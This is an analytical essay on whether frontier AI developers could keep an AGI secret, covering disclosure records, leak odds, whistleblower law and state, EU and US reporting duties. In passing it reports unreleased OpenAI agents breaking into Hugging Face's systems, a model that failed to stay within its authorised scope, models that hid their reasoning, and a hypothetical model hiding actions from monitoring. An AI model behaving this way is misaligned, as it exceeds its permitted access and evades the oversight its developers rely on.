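- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was the one in Mathlib. This matters because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its stated conclusion, but not that the conclusion is the famous problem.
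- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in all the others.

The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a proof of a broader version. By early December, nobody had published a complete human-readable proof in a journal, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay institute had not decided whether to award its prize, and its president said the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understood it. The proof is very probably correct, but official recognition may take years.

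The result surprised well-informed outsiders. Understanding AI reports that a group of forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of this one. Even after the announcement, bettors on Polymarket put the chance of an official declaration by the end of the year at only 26%, though those odds reflected expectations about how fast institutions move as well as about the mathematics.

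It is harder to tell what the proof shows about the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said people had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Another possibility, raised in the same article, is that the kind of intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Outsiders could settle much of this by testing the model on other work, but they don't have access to it.

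Anthropic was more informative about another project, in which Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. It wrote that it had used an internal research model "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". The project began in early August and Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, so by Anthropic's description, customers got a comparable model about a month later. Such a statement takes one line and reveals nothing about the method. If a developer published one about its best internal model every month, outsiders could track the gap between internal and released models much more closely.

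### Models outsiders heard about because something went wrong

OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly, on 16 July, before anyone could say whose models were involved. OpenAI realized on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day.

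The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned to sell it. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The cancellation didn't keep the whole product line private for long, since outsiders were testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November. But if OpenAI had intended 6.1 only for its own researchers, there would have been no cancelled launch to report, and the public might not have learned about the model.

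### The "AGI era"

The closest any frontier developer has come to announcing AGI was at OpenAI's press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the account that Siegler quotes, Brockman conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Imagining people looking back in a couple of years to ask when AGI had been created, he said, "I think it's going to be about this time," and added that "it might be about this model". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which became the headline.

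Most of what he said was weaker than the headline. He predicted how others would judge Astra in hindsight, which nobody could refute that day. He said the company had reached AGI, but only as his personal belief. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the old agreement with Microsoft.

OpenAI's written materials were more cautious still. In *AI is now superior to humans*, Goldstuck points out that the launch page called Astra the company's most intelligent and aligned model but did not declare it to be AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* also found no formal claim of AGI. Someone who read only the launch page would not have known that OpenAI's president thought the company had reached AGI.

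A company might choose this arrangement to get publicity from a claim without having to defend it. Its leaders may also have simply disagreed, and there is some evidence that they did. Days before the launch, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Pachocki wrote in "An Alien Mind", his essay about Astra, that AI could only "simulate facets of human behaviour". Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, read the end of the essay as an admission that the company had not yet reached AGI. Counting Mark Chen's estimate of 80%, OpenAI's leaders had given the public four different views of AGI within a few days.

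No outside body had confirmed Greg Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived. Brockman mentioned a US government review of the model, but that review is voluntary and does not clear the model for release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

Jensen Huang was less guarded, according to the Free Press Journal. He wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI, credited Nvidia's hardware and said another 400,000 of its chips were on the way, the paper reported. He has an obvious interest in the claim because his company sells the hardware. He had also said in March that AGI had been achieved, so it is unclear what Astra added to his assessment in September.

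Gary Marcus disputed the claim the same day, though Diario TI points out that his own list of ten criteria is a proposal, not an accepted standard. Other researchers raised different objections in Information Age. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. He may well be right. His test suits a definition of AGI that requires a system to match every human mental ability, but a system could fail it and still match skilled adults at most cognitive tasks.

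Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that a high score shows strong performance on one test but cannot show that a system belongs to a new category of intelligence. She does not think the public evidence establishes that Astra is AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument is a good reason to treat Brockman's claim as unproven, but not to think it false, because showing that would also require a stable definition.

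Siegler thought that OpenAI was being flippant, and that the AGI claim drew attention away from more important information about how AI was contributing to its own development. OpenAI had said that Astra was its first release for which earlier models played a significant part in supervising training.

The episode was very different from what a critic had predicted three years earlier. In September 2023 an anonymous account posted that AGI "has been achieved internally" at OpenAI. Altman repeated the phrase on Reddit a week later, then edited his comment to say he was joking. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* treated the joke as a rehearsal and predicted that someone with authority, most likely Altman, would one day make the claim seriously, after OpenAI had agreed internally and gathered evidence that outsiders could not easily refute. It doubted that the company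 would allow an independent audit.

Brockman spoke for himself, hedged, and made the claim about a model that customers could use within days. Outsiders could test it, and they soon found professional work that it did badly. Because he spoke informally, it was also unclear whether OpenAI had announced AGI. A bet on that question would pay out if its rules counted a statement by the company's president, but not if they required an official declaration.

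### What a record of disclosures leaves out

In the public cases, OpenAI and Anthropic were quick to share results, slower to share models and very reluctant to share methods. This is limited evidence that a company with AGI would reveal even what the system had done, because the quickest disclosures were all in mathematics, where an announcement brings prestige, outsiders can check the claim, and rivals learn fairly little from a finished proof about how to build the model. An advance in automating AI research is valuable for as long as rivals lack it, so a developer has much more reason to keep quiet about it.

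A more serious problem is that the table cannot include an advance that a developer successfully kept secret. Each case is there because the company disclosed it, somebody leaked it, or a model caused trouble outside the company. Even the starting dates for GPT-4 and Mythos come from the companies, which could have kept them private.

The record also makes delays look shorter than they are, because long ones may not have ended yet. Suppose a company makes an advance on the first day of every month from January to December. It announces every other advance, starting with January's, after one month, and the rest after eight months. By the end of December, outsiders know about all six of the quick ones but only two of the slow ones, those from February and April. They calculate an average delay of 2.75 months, when the true average is 4.5. The short delays of late 2026 may partly reflect this.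 Daniel Kokotajlo's guess that three to nine months usually passed before an announcement could be right even if most observed delays are shorter.

None of this is evidence that a company is hiding AGI. A successful concealment would not appear in the public record, so counting more announcements cannot show whether any have happened.

Court exhibits and independent reviews can partly show what share of its major advances a company has hidden, because the company does not choose each item that comes out. If they keep revealing major advances that nobody outside had heard of, the hidden share is probably large. METR's review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is an early example. It revealed an acceleration that the public could easily have missed. It also found that AI mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers, which is evidence against a hidden AGI at that company in October. There is no comparable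 published review of the other frontier developers.

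## Whether a secret could be kept

If a developer hid an AGI, people inside the company would still work with it every day. How long the developer could keep the secret would depend on how many of them knew, what they would lose by talking, and how much outsiders could work out on their own.

### What insiders told Axios

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published the investigation in which more than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources described the debate over keeping such models internal and a disagreement about safety. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the safety problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources said the most advanced models were hard to control in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning. Several employees thought executives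 no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own detriment, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson described what the unreleased models could do.

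According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, one option under discussion is to offer advanced systems only through limited products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians. Customers could then benefit from an AGI without being able to test how general it was.

The story is hard to dismiss because it has many sources and fits what the companies have shown in public, including the mathematical results from unreleased models. But IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios did not name the employees. The two dozen employees may also have made far fewer than two dozen independent observations, since colleagues read the same internal messages and repeat each other's impressions. An employee who wants AI development to slow down has a reason to stress the danger, and one who owns shares has a reason to stress the power. Without published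 measurements, "far more powerful" could describe a model that does a few more hours of work unaided or one that could replace most of the staff.

The investigation is therefore good evidence that a gap exists between the companies' internal and public models, and that it worries people who have seen it, but weak evidence of how large the gap is. Both companies had already failed to hide that they had stronger models, though they had done much better at hiding what those models could do.

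### How many people can know

A secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. Suppose that each person who knows has the same small chance *p* of revealing it in a year, and that people decide independently. The chance that *N* people keep the secret for *T* years is then:

(1 − *p*)^(*N* × *T*)

If *p*, each person's chance of leaking the secret in a year, is one in a thousand, 50 people have a 95% chance of keeping it for a year. For 2,000 people, the chance is 14% for a year and 37% for six months. Real people don't decide independently, because one leak can encourage others and punishing one leaker can deter them. A company can also choose the people it trusts most. Still, the calculation shows why Kokotajlo expected an AGI project to restrict knowledge to a few teams, the leadership and security staff.

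An internal AGI is valuable mainly because it can do research, so a company gets less out of it if most of its researchers can't use it. In 2026, enough Anthropic employees were using the company's most capable internal model for it to poll them about the model on Slack. A company would have less need to give many researchers access to a system that could replace most of them, since a small group could then run a large research programme by itself.

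### What keeps staff quiet

AI companies use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from revealing private information, which would normally include the test scores of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no secrets.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower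 laws did not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried them were not illegal.

Owning company shares can give employees a reason to stay quiet, even without any special agreement. An employee whose savings are mostly in company stock loses money if a leak leads to an investigation or a shutdown. This incentive may weaken after the company goes public, because staff can eventually sell their shares and put the money elsewhere.

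Employees may also fear dismissal, and it can be hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns.

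### Which disclosures the law protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some of these people. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a violation of the law, including SB 53. "Covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a danger that breaks no law. The number of covered employees is unclear. A mathematician who first noticed that a model could do almost anything might well not be one.

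The danger must also be very large. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a biological, nuclear or similar weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

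Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and *California § 1107.1* (2025) forbids contracts that prevent this. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. But legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Employees can sue for damages, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, and Kokotajlo had almost 200 times that amount at stake.

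The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect reports of federal law violations involving AI, and of failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI at or beyond the state of the art. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

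According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, although its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

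An employee who believed that their company had AGI would therefore need to consider carefully what to report:

- A report that the company has AGI and has not announced it probably gets no protection from SB 53 or the federal bill. It describes no danger, and no violation unless another rule required the announcement.
- A report that the AGI could carry out a devastating cyberattack, and that the company has done nothing about it, has a much better chance. SB 53 would protect a covered employee if the possible damage were large enough, and the federal bill would protect staff and contractors.
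- A report that the company misled the public about the catastrophic risks of its model would be open to any employee under California law.
- A report that a foreign government could easily steal the AGI would fit the federal bill's provision on security.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists journalists or the public among the people to whom a worker may report, so neither would have protected anyone for talking to Axios. Even if an employee used either one successfully, the disclosure would be confidential, and the recipient might do little with it. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

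Some developers are also federal contractors. Existing laws protect employees of most federal contractors when they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to members of Congress, among others, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). This could matter if, as Kokotajlo predicted, a developer tells the White House about AGI but not the public. An executive order of 20 November 2026 requires contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Congress might then learn little from the company, but the order leaves the employees' protections in place.

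Congress can also summon witnesses. After the Axios investigation, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Their oversight plans include examining how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sworn testimony from named witnesses, supported by documents, would be much stronger evidence than anonymous quotations. But members of Congress would need to know whom to call and what to ask.

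### What outsiders could notice

People outside a company can look for traces of an unusually capable system, though each has other possible causes.

| Sign | What it could reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and power use | A very large training run, or heavy use unrelated to customer demand | An ordinary large model, or experiments that failed |
| Sudden research output | Ability in fields where outsiders can check the results | Long human effort, or a system that is strong in only one field |
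| Hiring | A company that does more research while recruiting fewer researchers | Cost-cutting or a change of strategy |
| Product speed | Faster research inside the company | More chips, more staff or smaller updates |

Power use is the hardest of these to hide. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. Assuming, for illustration, that each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site would draw more than 150 megawatts, and the local power company would know. The company might be able to tell training from serving users if it had detailed records, because demand from users rises and falls during the day while a training run continues overnight. But AI agents doing research would also work overnight, so the company could not tell from those records whether the site was running an AGI or training an ordinary model.

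Research results are better evidence of ability, because a weak model is very unlikely to produce a correct proof of a famous conjecture. Outsiders learned more about Anthropic's unreleased models from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis than they could have from any electricity bill. But a developer that wanted to hide an AGI could withhold such results, or publish a few at a time under its researchers' names. A lack of surprising results would therefore be weak evidence about whether a company had AGI.

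A company might recruit fewer researchers because AI does their work or because it has run short of money. Its accounts could help show which. If spending on computing rose sharply while salaries stayed flat and revenue grew slowly, the company would probably be using a lot of AI itself, though the accounts would not show whether the AI was any good.

The pace of product releases can mislead outsiders about the pace of research, because a developer that kept its best models internal might release products more slowly just as its research accelerated. Anthropic continued to release models, but METR still needed unreleased ones to see clearly that progress there had sped up.

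Accidents may reveal more than any of these signs. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the two OpenAI models involved in the July attack on Hugging Face was an advanced internal prototype. The attack also reached a customer of Modal, another technology firm. A developer can ask its staff to keep quiet about a model, but it has no such authority over other companies whose systems the model breaks into.

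### Two scientific secrets

Physicists tried to keep part of their field secret just before and during the Second World War. Chemists in Berlin found evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and other scientists soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged colleagues to withhold results on whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, whose groups had delayed their papers, then published too.

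A more organised effort worked better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a system in the United States under which journal editors sent sensitive papers to a committee and authors agreed to delay publication. Some papers appeared only after the war. Fermi also kept quiet about measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite would not work and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence contributed to their mistake.

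In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals and wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a bomb. He could infer this because the scientists who wrote them had been publishing regularly. If an AI company had never published much about its methods, nobody would notice when it stopped.

British cryptographers kept a secret for much longer. By 1970 James Ellis, of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had shown that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another the next year. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then published essentially the same method as Cocks's.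 These ideas became the basis of security on the internet, but GCHQ did not acknowledge its earlier work until December 1997.

GCHQ therefore hid its own discovery for more than two decades, but it kept the idea from the rest of the world for only about six years. Its own discovery stayed hidden partly because very few people knew about it, and they faced criminal penalties for talking. Outsiders also had almost nothing to notice, because the discovery was a piece of mathematics that needed no factory and GCHQ made little use of it.

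### How an AI company differs

A frontier developer has thousands of employees, most of them bound by contracts rather than official secrets laws. They can leave to join a rival or start a company, and they take what they know about the developer's progress with them, even if their contracts forbid them to disclose it. Investors expect news about how the company spends their money, and what they receive can leak, as did the letter behind Patel's figures on Anthropic's computing. A cloud partner can see how many chips a developer uses and when.

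An AI developer's partners don't necessarily understand what the chips it uses are doing. Even Microsoft struggled to learn how OpenAI's models reasoned. A developer that owned its data centres and no longer needed outside money would have to keep the secret from fewer people.

The company would also have to use an AGI to benefit from it, which GCHQ did not have to do with its mathematics. Heavy use involves more staff, takes more computing power and creates more chances for an accident. A company of this kind would therefore probably struggle to hide for more than a year that it had something much better than its public models. It could hide the details of the model's abilities for longer, since only a small group needs to see the full test results.

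A leak about AGI would also be easier to deny than a leak about fission or cryptography. If someone had leaked Cocks's method, any competent mathematician could have checked that it worked. An employee who said their company had AGI would be giving an opinion, unless they also provided test results or a way to use the model. The company could truthfully answer that experts disagree about what the term means.

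A developer may not need to keep the secret for long. If AI is already speeding up its research, even a few months of secrecy could give it a large lead before outsiders can respond.

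## What existing law would require

No law in force requires a company to announce that it has reached AGI. Several laws would still apply to a developer that had, because they cover models trained with a great deal of computing power, models that could cause a disaster, and companies that sell shares.

Suppose a developer in San Francisco finishes testing a new model on Monday, 1 February 2027 (day 0). The results show that the model outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so it meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. Only the company's researchers in California and New York start to use it. The company already sells older models and had revenue of several billion dollars in 2026. Nothing has gone wrong so far.

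### California

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers any "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful calculations a second, would pass that number in about 12 days. The model in the example almost certainly counts. A developer that found a way to train AGI with far fewer calculations might have no obligations under the law for that model.

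Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence, so it could stay below that threshold however powerful its models became.

A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party other than an outside evaluator. The developer in the example hasn't deployed anything, so it doesn't have to publish a report.

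It does owe the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If this developer files at the end of each calendar quarter, its first summary after the discovery is due on 31 March (day 58).

An honest assessment would probably have to mention some of what the model can do. Paid work includes virology and network security, so a model that outperformed people at most paid work might well be able to give expert help with a weapon, which is one of the dangers the law lists. But the developer sends only a summary, which covers only catastrophic risk. The developer could write that it had assessed an unreleased model, that the model was strong in biology and hacking, and that its safeguards kept the risk low. Even an official who read this carefully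 would not learn that the model could also do the work of an accountant or a lawyer.

The public would see even less, because AGORA's text exempts the summaries from California's public records law and requires the office to limit access to staff who need to know. Officials may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the provision allowing this does not mention the internal-use summaries. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, which will not cover models that have caused none. The legislators wrote in their findings that public trust would benefit from information about "frontier AI capabilities", but the duties they imposed mostly concern catastrophic risk.

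SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer would probably break this rule if it told reporters that its internal models were no more dangerous than its public ones while its own tests showed the opposite. Falsely saying "we do not have AGI" probably would not break the rule, because that is a statement about general ability rather than catastrophic risk.

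The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, which works out to $1 million about every 15 minutes.

### Rules that a developer writes for itself

SB 53 may have more effect through its requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can penalise a developer that fails to do so. The framework must explain how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

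This can turn a company's own threshold into something close to a legal duty. Suppose the framework in the example commits the company to publishing a risk report within 30 days if a model could replace its research staff. The model has reached that level, so the company would have to publish by day 30 or face a penalty. The public would learn most of what matters, even though the rule would not use the word "AGI".

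But the company writes the thresholds and can change them, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could also keep its more demanding promises in a separate voluntary policy that the law doesn't enforce. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, conceded on OpenAI's behalf that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

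The law also lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from a published document if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a developer that told the federal government about its model and accepted a secret contract might not have to tell California.

### New York and Illinois

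New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a month before day 0. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the researchers in New York bring the model under the law. The act requires the same published framework and release reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Every three months, the developer must also send a confidential summary of the risks from internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

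Large developers must file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, if few people own the company, its owners. From this, the regulator would learn before day 0 that the company worked with frontier models, but not what any of them could do.

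When the governor first signed the act, in December 2025, her office announced planned penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill had allowed ten times as much, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so members of the public could not sue over a violation.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026, is the first of the three state laws to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also send regular summaries of internal-use risk to the state's emergency management agency (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The penalties match the ones New York announced.

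Under the Illinois rules, some disclosure duties start in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't start until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The later date would be day 334 in the example. If AI was already speeding up the company's research, the model might be several generations old by then.

An audit could still reveal more than a summary, because an auditor with enough access might find the test results from day 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. But the auditor's job is to check whether the company has complied with the law, so a company that followed its framework could receive a clean report even if it had an unannounced AGI.

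### If something goes wrong

The state laws set much shorter deadlines for incidents. Suppose on day 22 staff discover that the model has been hiding some of its actions from the company's monitoring software. In California this is a "critical safety incident" if the model used deception to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer would then have 15 days, until day 37, to tell the state. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so it would probably have to tell those states by day 25. If people faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois would allow only 24 hours.

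The state's incident form includes a question about whether internal use was involved, so for the first time a government would learn that an unreleased model had done something alarming. But the report would be prompted by the model's misbehavior, so a well-behaved AGI would not lead to one, however capable it was.

Every item on California's list except deception of this kind requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, would therefore count only if it caused enormous damage or the model had also deceived its developer in this way.

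### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 calculations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that number carries "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. With the chips in the earlier example, a training run would reach the threshold after about 28 hours. The company would know this from its plans, so the notification deadline would pass long before day 0.

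If the Act applies, the Commission would therefore hear about the model early, but the notification would be about the amount of computing used to train it. On day 0, when the company learns something new about what the model can do, it would not have to notify the Commission again.

Providers of such models must also test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives more detail on these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, while Meta refused. SB 53 makes developers publish information that the Act has them give directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright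 Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the Act, the public might see only the model's name on the Commission's list of models with systemic risk.

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this covers a model that the company never releases. The Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On this reading, the developer in the example has no duties under the Act.

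The opposing argument starts from the Act's preamble, which exempts a company's own model from the rules if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If a developer's AGI writes the code and training data for the company's next public chatbot, that use is arguably essential, because the company could hardly make the chatbot without it. A model that only proved theorems for the mathematics team would be much easier to exempt.

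That argument is fairly strong for an AGI, because its most valuable internal use would probably be building products or better models. But the preamble helps interpret the Act and does not create duties by itself. The developer in the example also uses its model only in the United States. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, and no court appears to have settled the question.

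The potential fines are far larger than the American states' penalties. They can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $35 billion in revenue, 3% is about $1 billion.

### The federal government

The United States once had a federal reporting rule that would probably have covered the model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 calculations and to share the results of safety tests, whether or not they planned a release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

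In June 2026 Trump signed an order that revived part of the safety review he had abolished. It gives the government access to powerful models before their public release. The final version allows 30 days for this, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Participation is voluntary, and the period depends on a planned release, so it doesn't apply to a model that the company intends to keep in-house. Outsiders also can't easily tell what the government expects of developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the White House discussed a new version of its framework with the main companies in August but did not publish it.

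A second order, which Trump signed on 29 September, announces "the Era of Super Intelligence" but only tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and the order places no duties on private companies. A federal document could therefore use "super intelligence" for software far short of AGI, such as a spam filter. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, though only Congress could adopt it.

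### The White House Accord

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. Brockman signed for OpenAI and Amodei for Anthropic. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
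- An internal team to make sure that those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer applies during training, so it would cover the model in the example well before day 0. But the monitoring it requires is for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking. The board committee would probably hear that the model was dangerous in one of those fields. Nothing requires anyone to assess how general the model is, or to tell the government or the public.

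Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the Accord as advocating steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. But the Accord's text sets a weaker standard, since an auditor could check a company's controls on a short visit without ever seeing the unreleased model in use.

The Accord is also voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not specify what an auditor must test. Trump called it "morally binding", but the document leaves open whether its steps should become law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered.

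Breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised its four layers and never built them would be taking a risk. Arnold & Porter add that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign them. A court might one day consider those expectations if a model injured someone. None of this would help someone find out whether a company had AGI.

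### What investors must be told

US securities law is the only existing law under which the public might learn about the model quite soon. It applies to "material" information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) involved a company that repeatedly denied it was discussing a merger, and then agreed to one. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

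Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, AGI would add $500 billion to its value, and its tests suggest a 20% chance that it has AGI. The expected gain is $100 billion, or 10% of the company's value, and investors would clearly want to know. At a 1% chance, the expected gain is $5 billion, or 0.5% of the company's value, and lawyers could argue about whether that matters to investors. Courts have set no numerical threshold. The calculation also doesn't depend on a definition of AGI, because it measures the money the model could bring in.

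A company can lawfully keep some material information secret, though. In *Basic*, the court noted that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to speak, and it treated "no comment" as a form of silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), Macquarie Infrastructure had not told investors how badly a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel might hurt its subsidiary's business of storing heavy fuel oil. The court held unanimously that, under the main rule against misleading statements, investors could not sue over a "pure omission" but could sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

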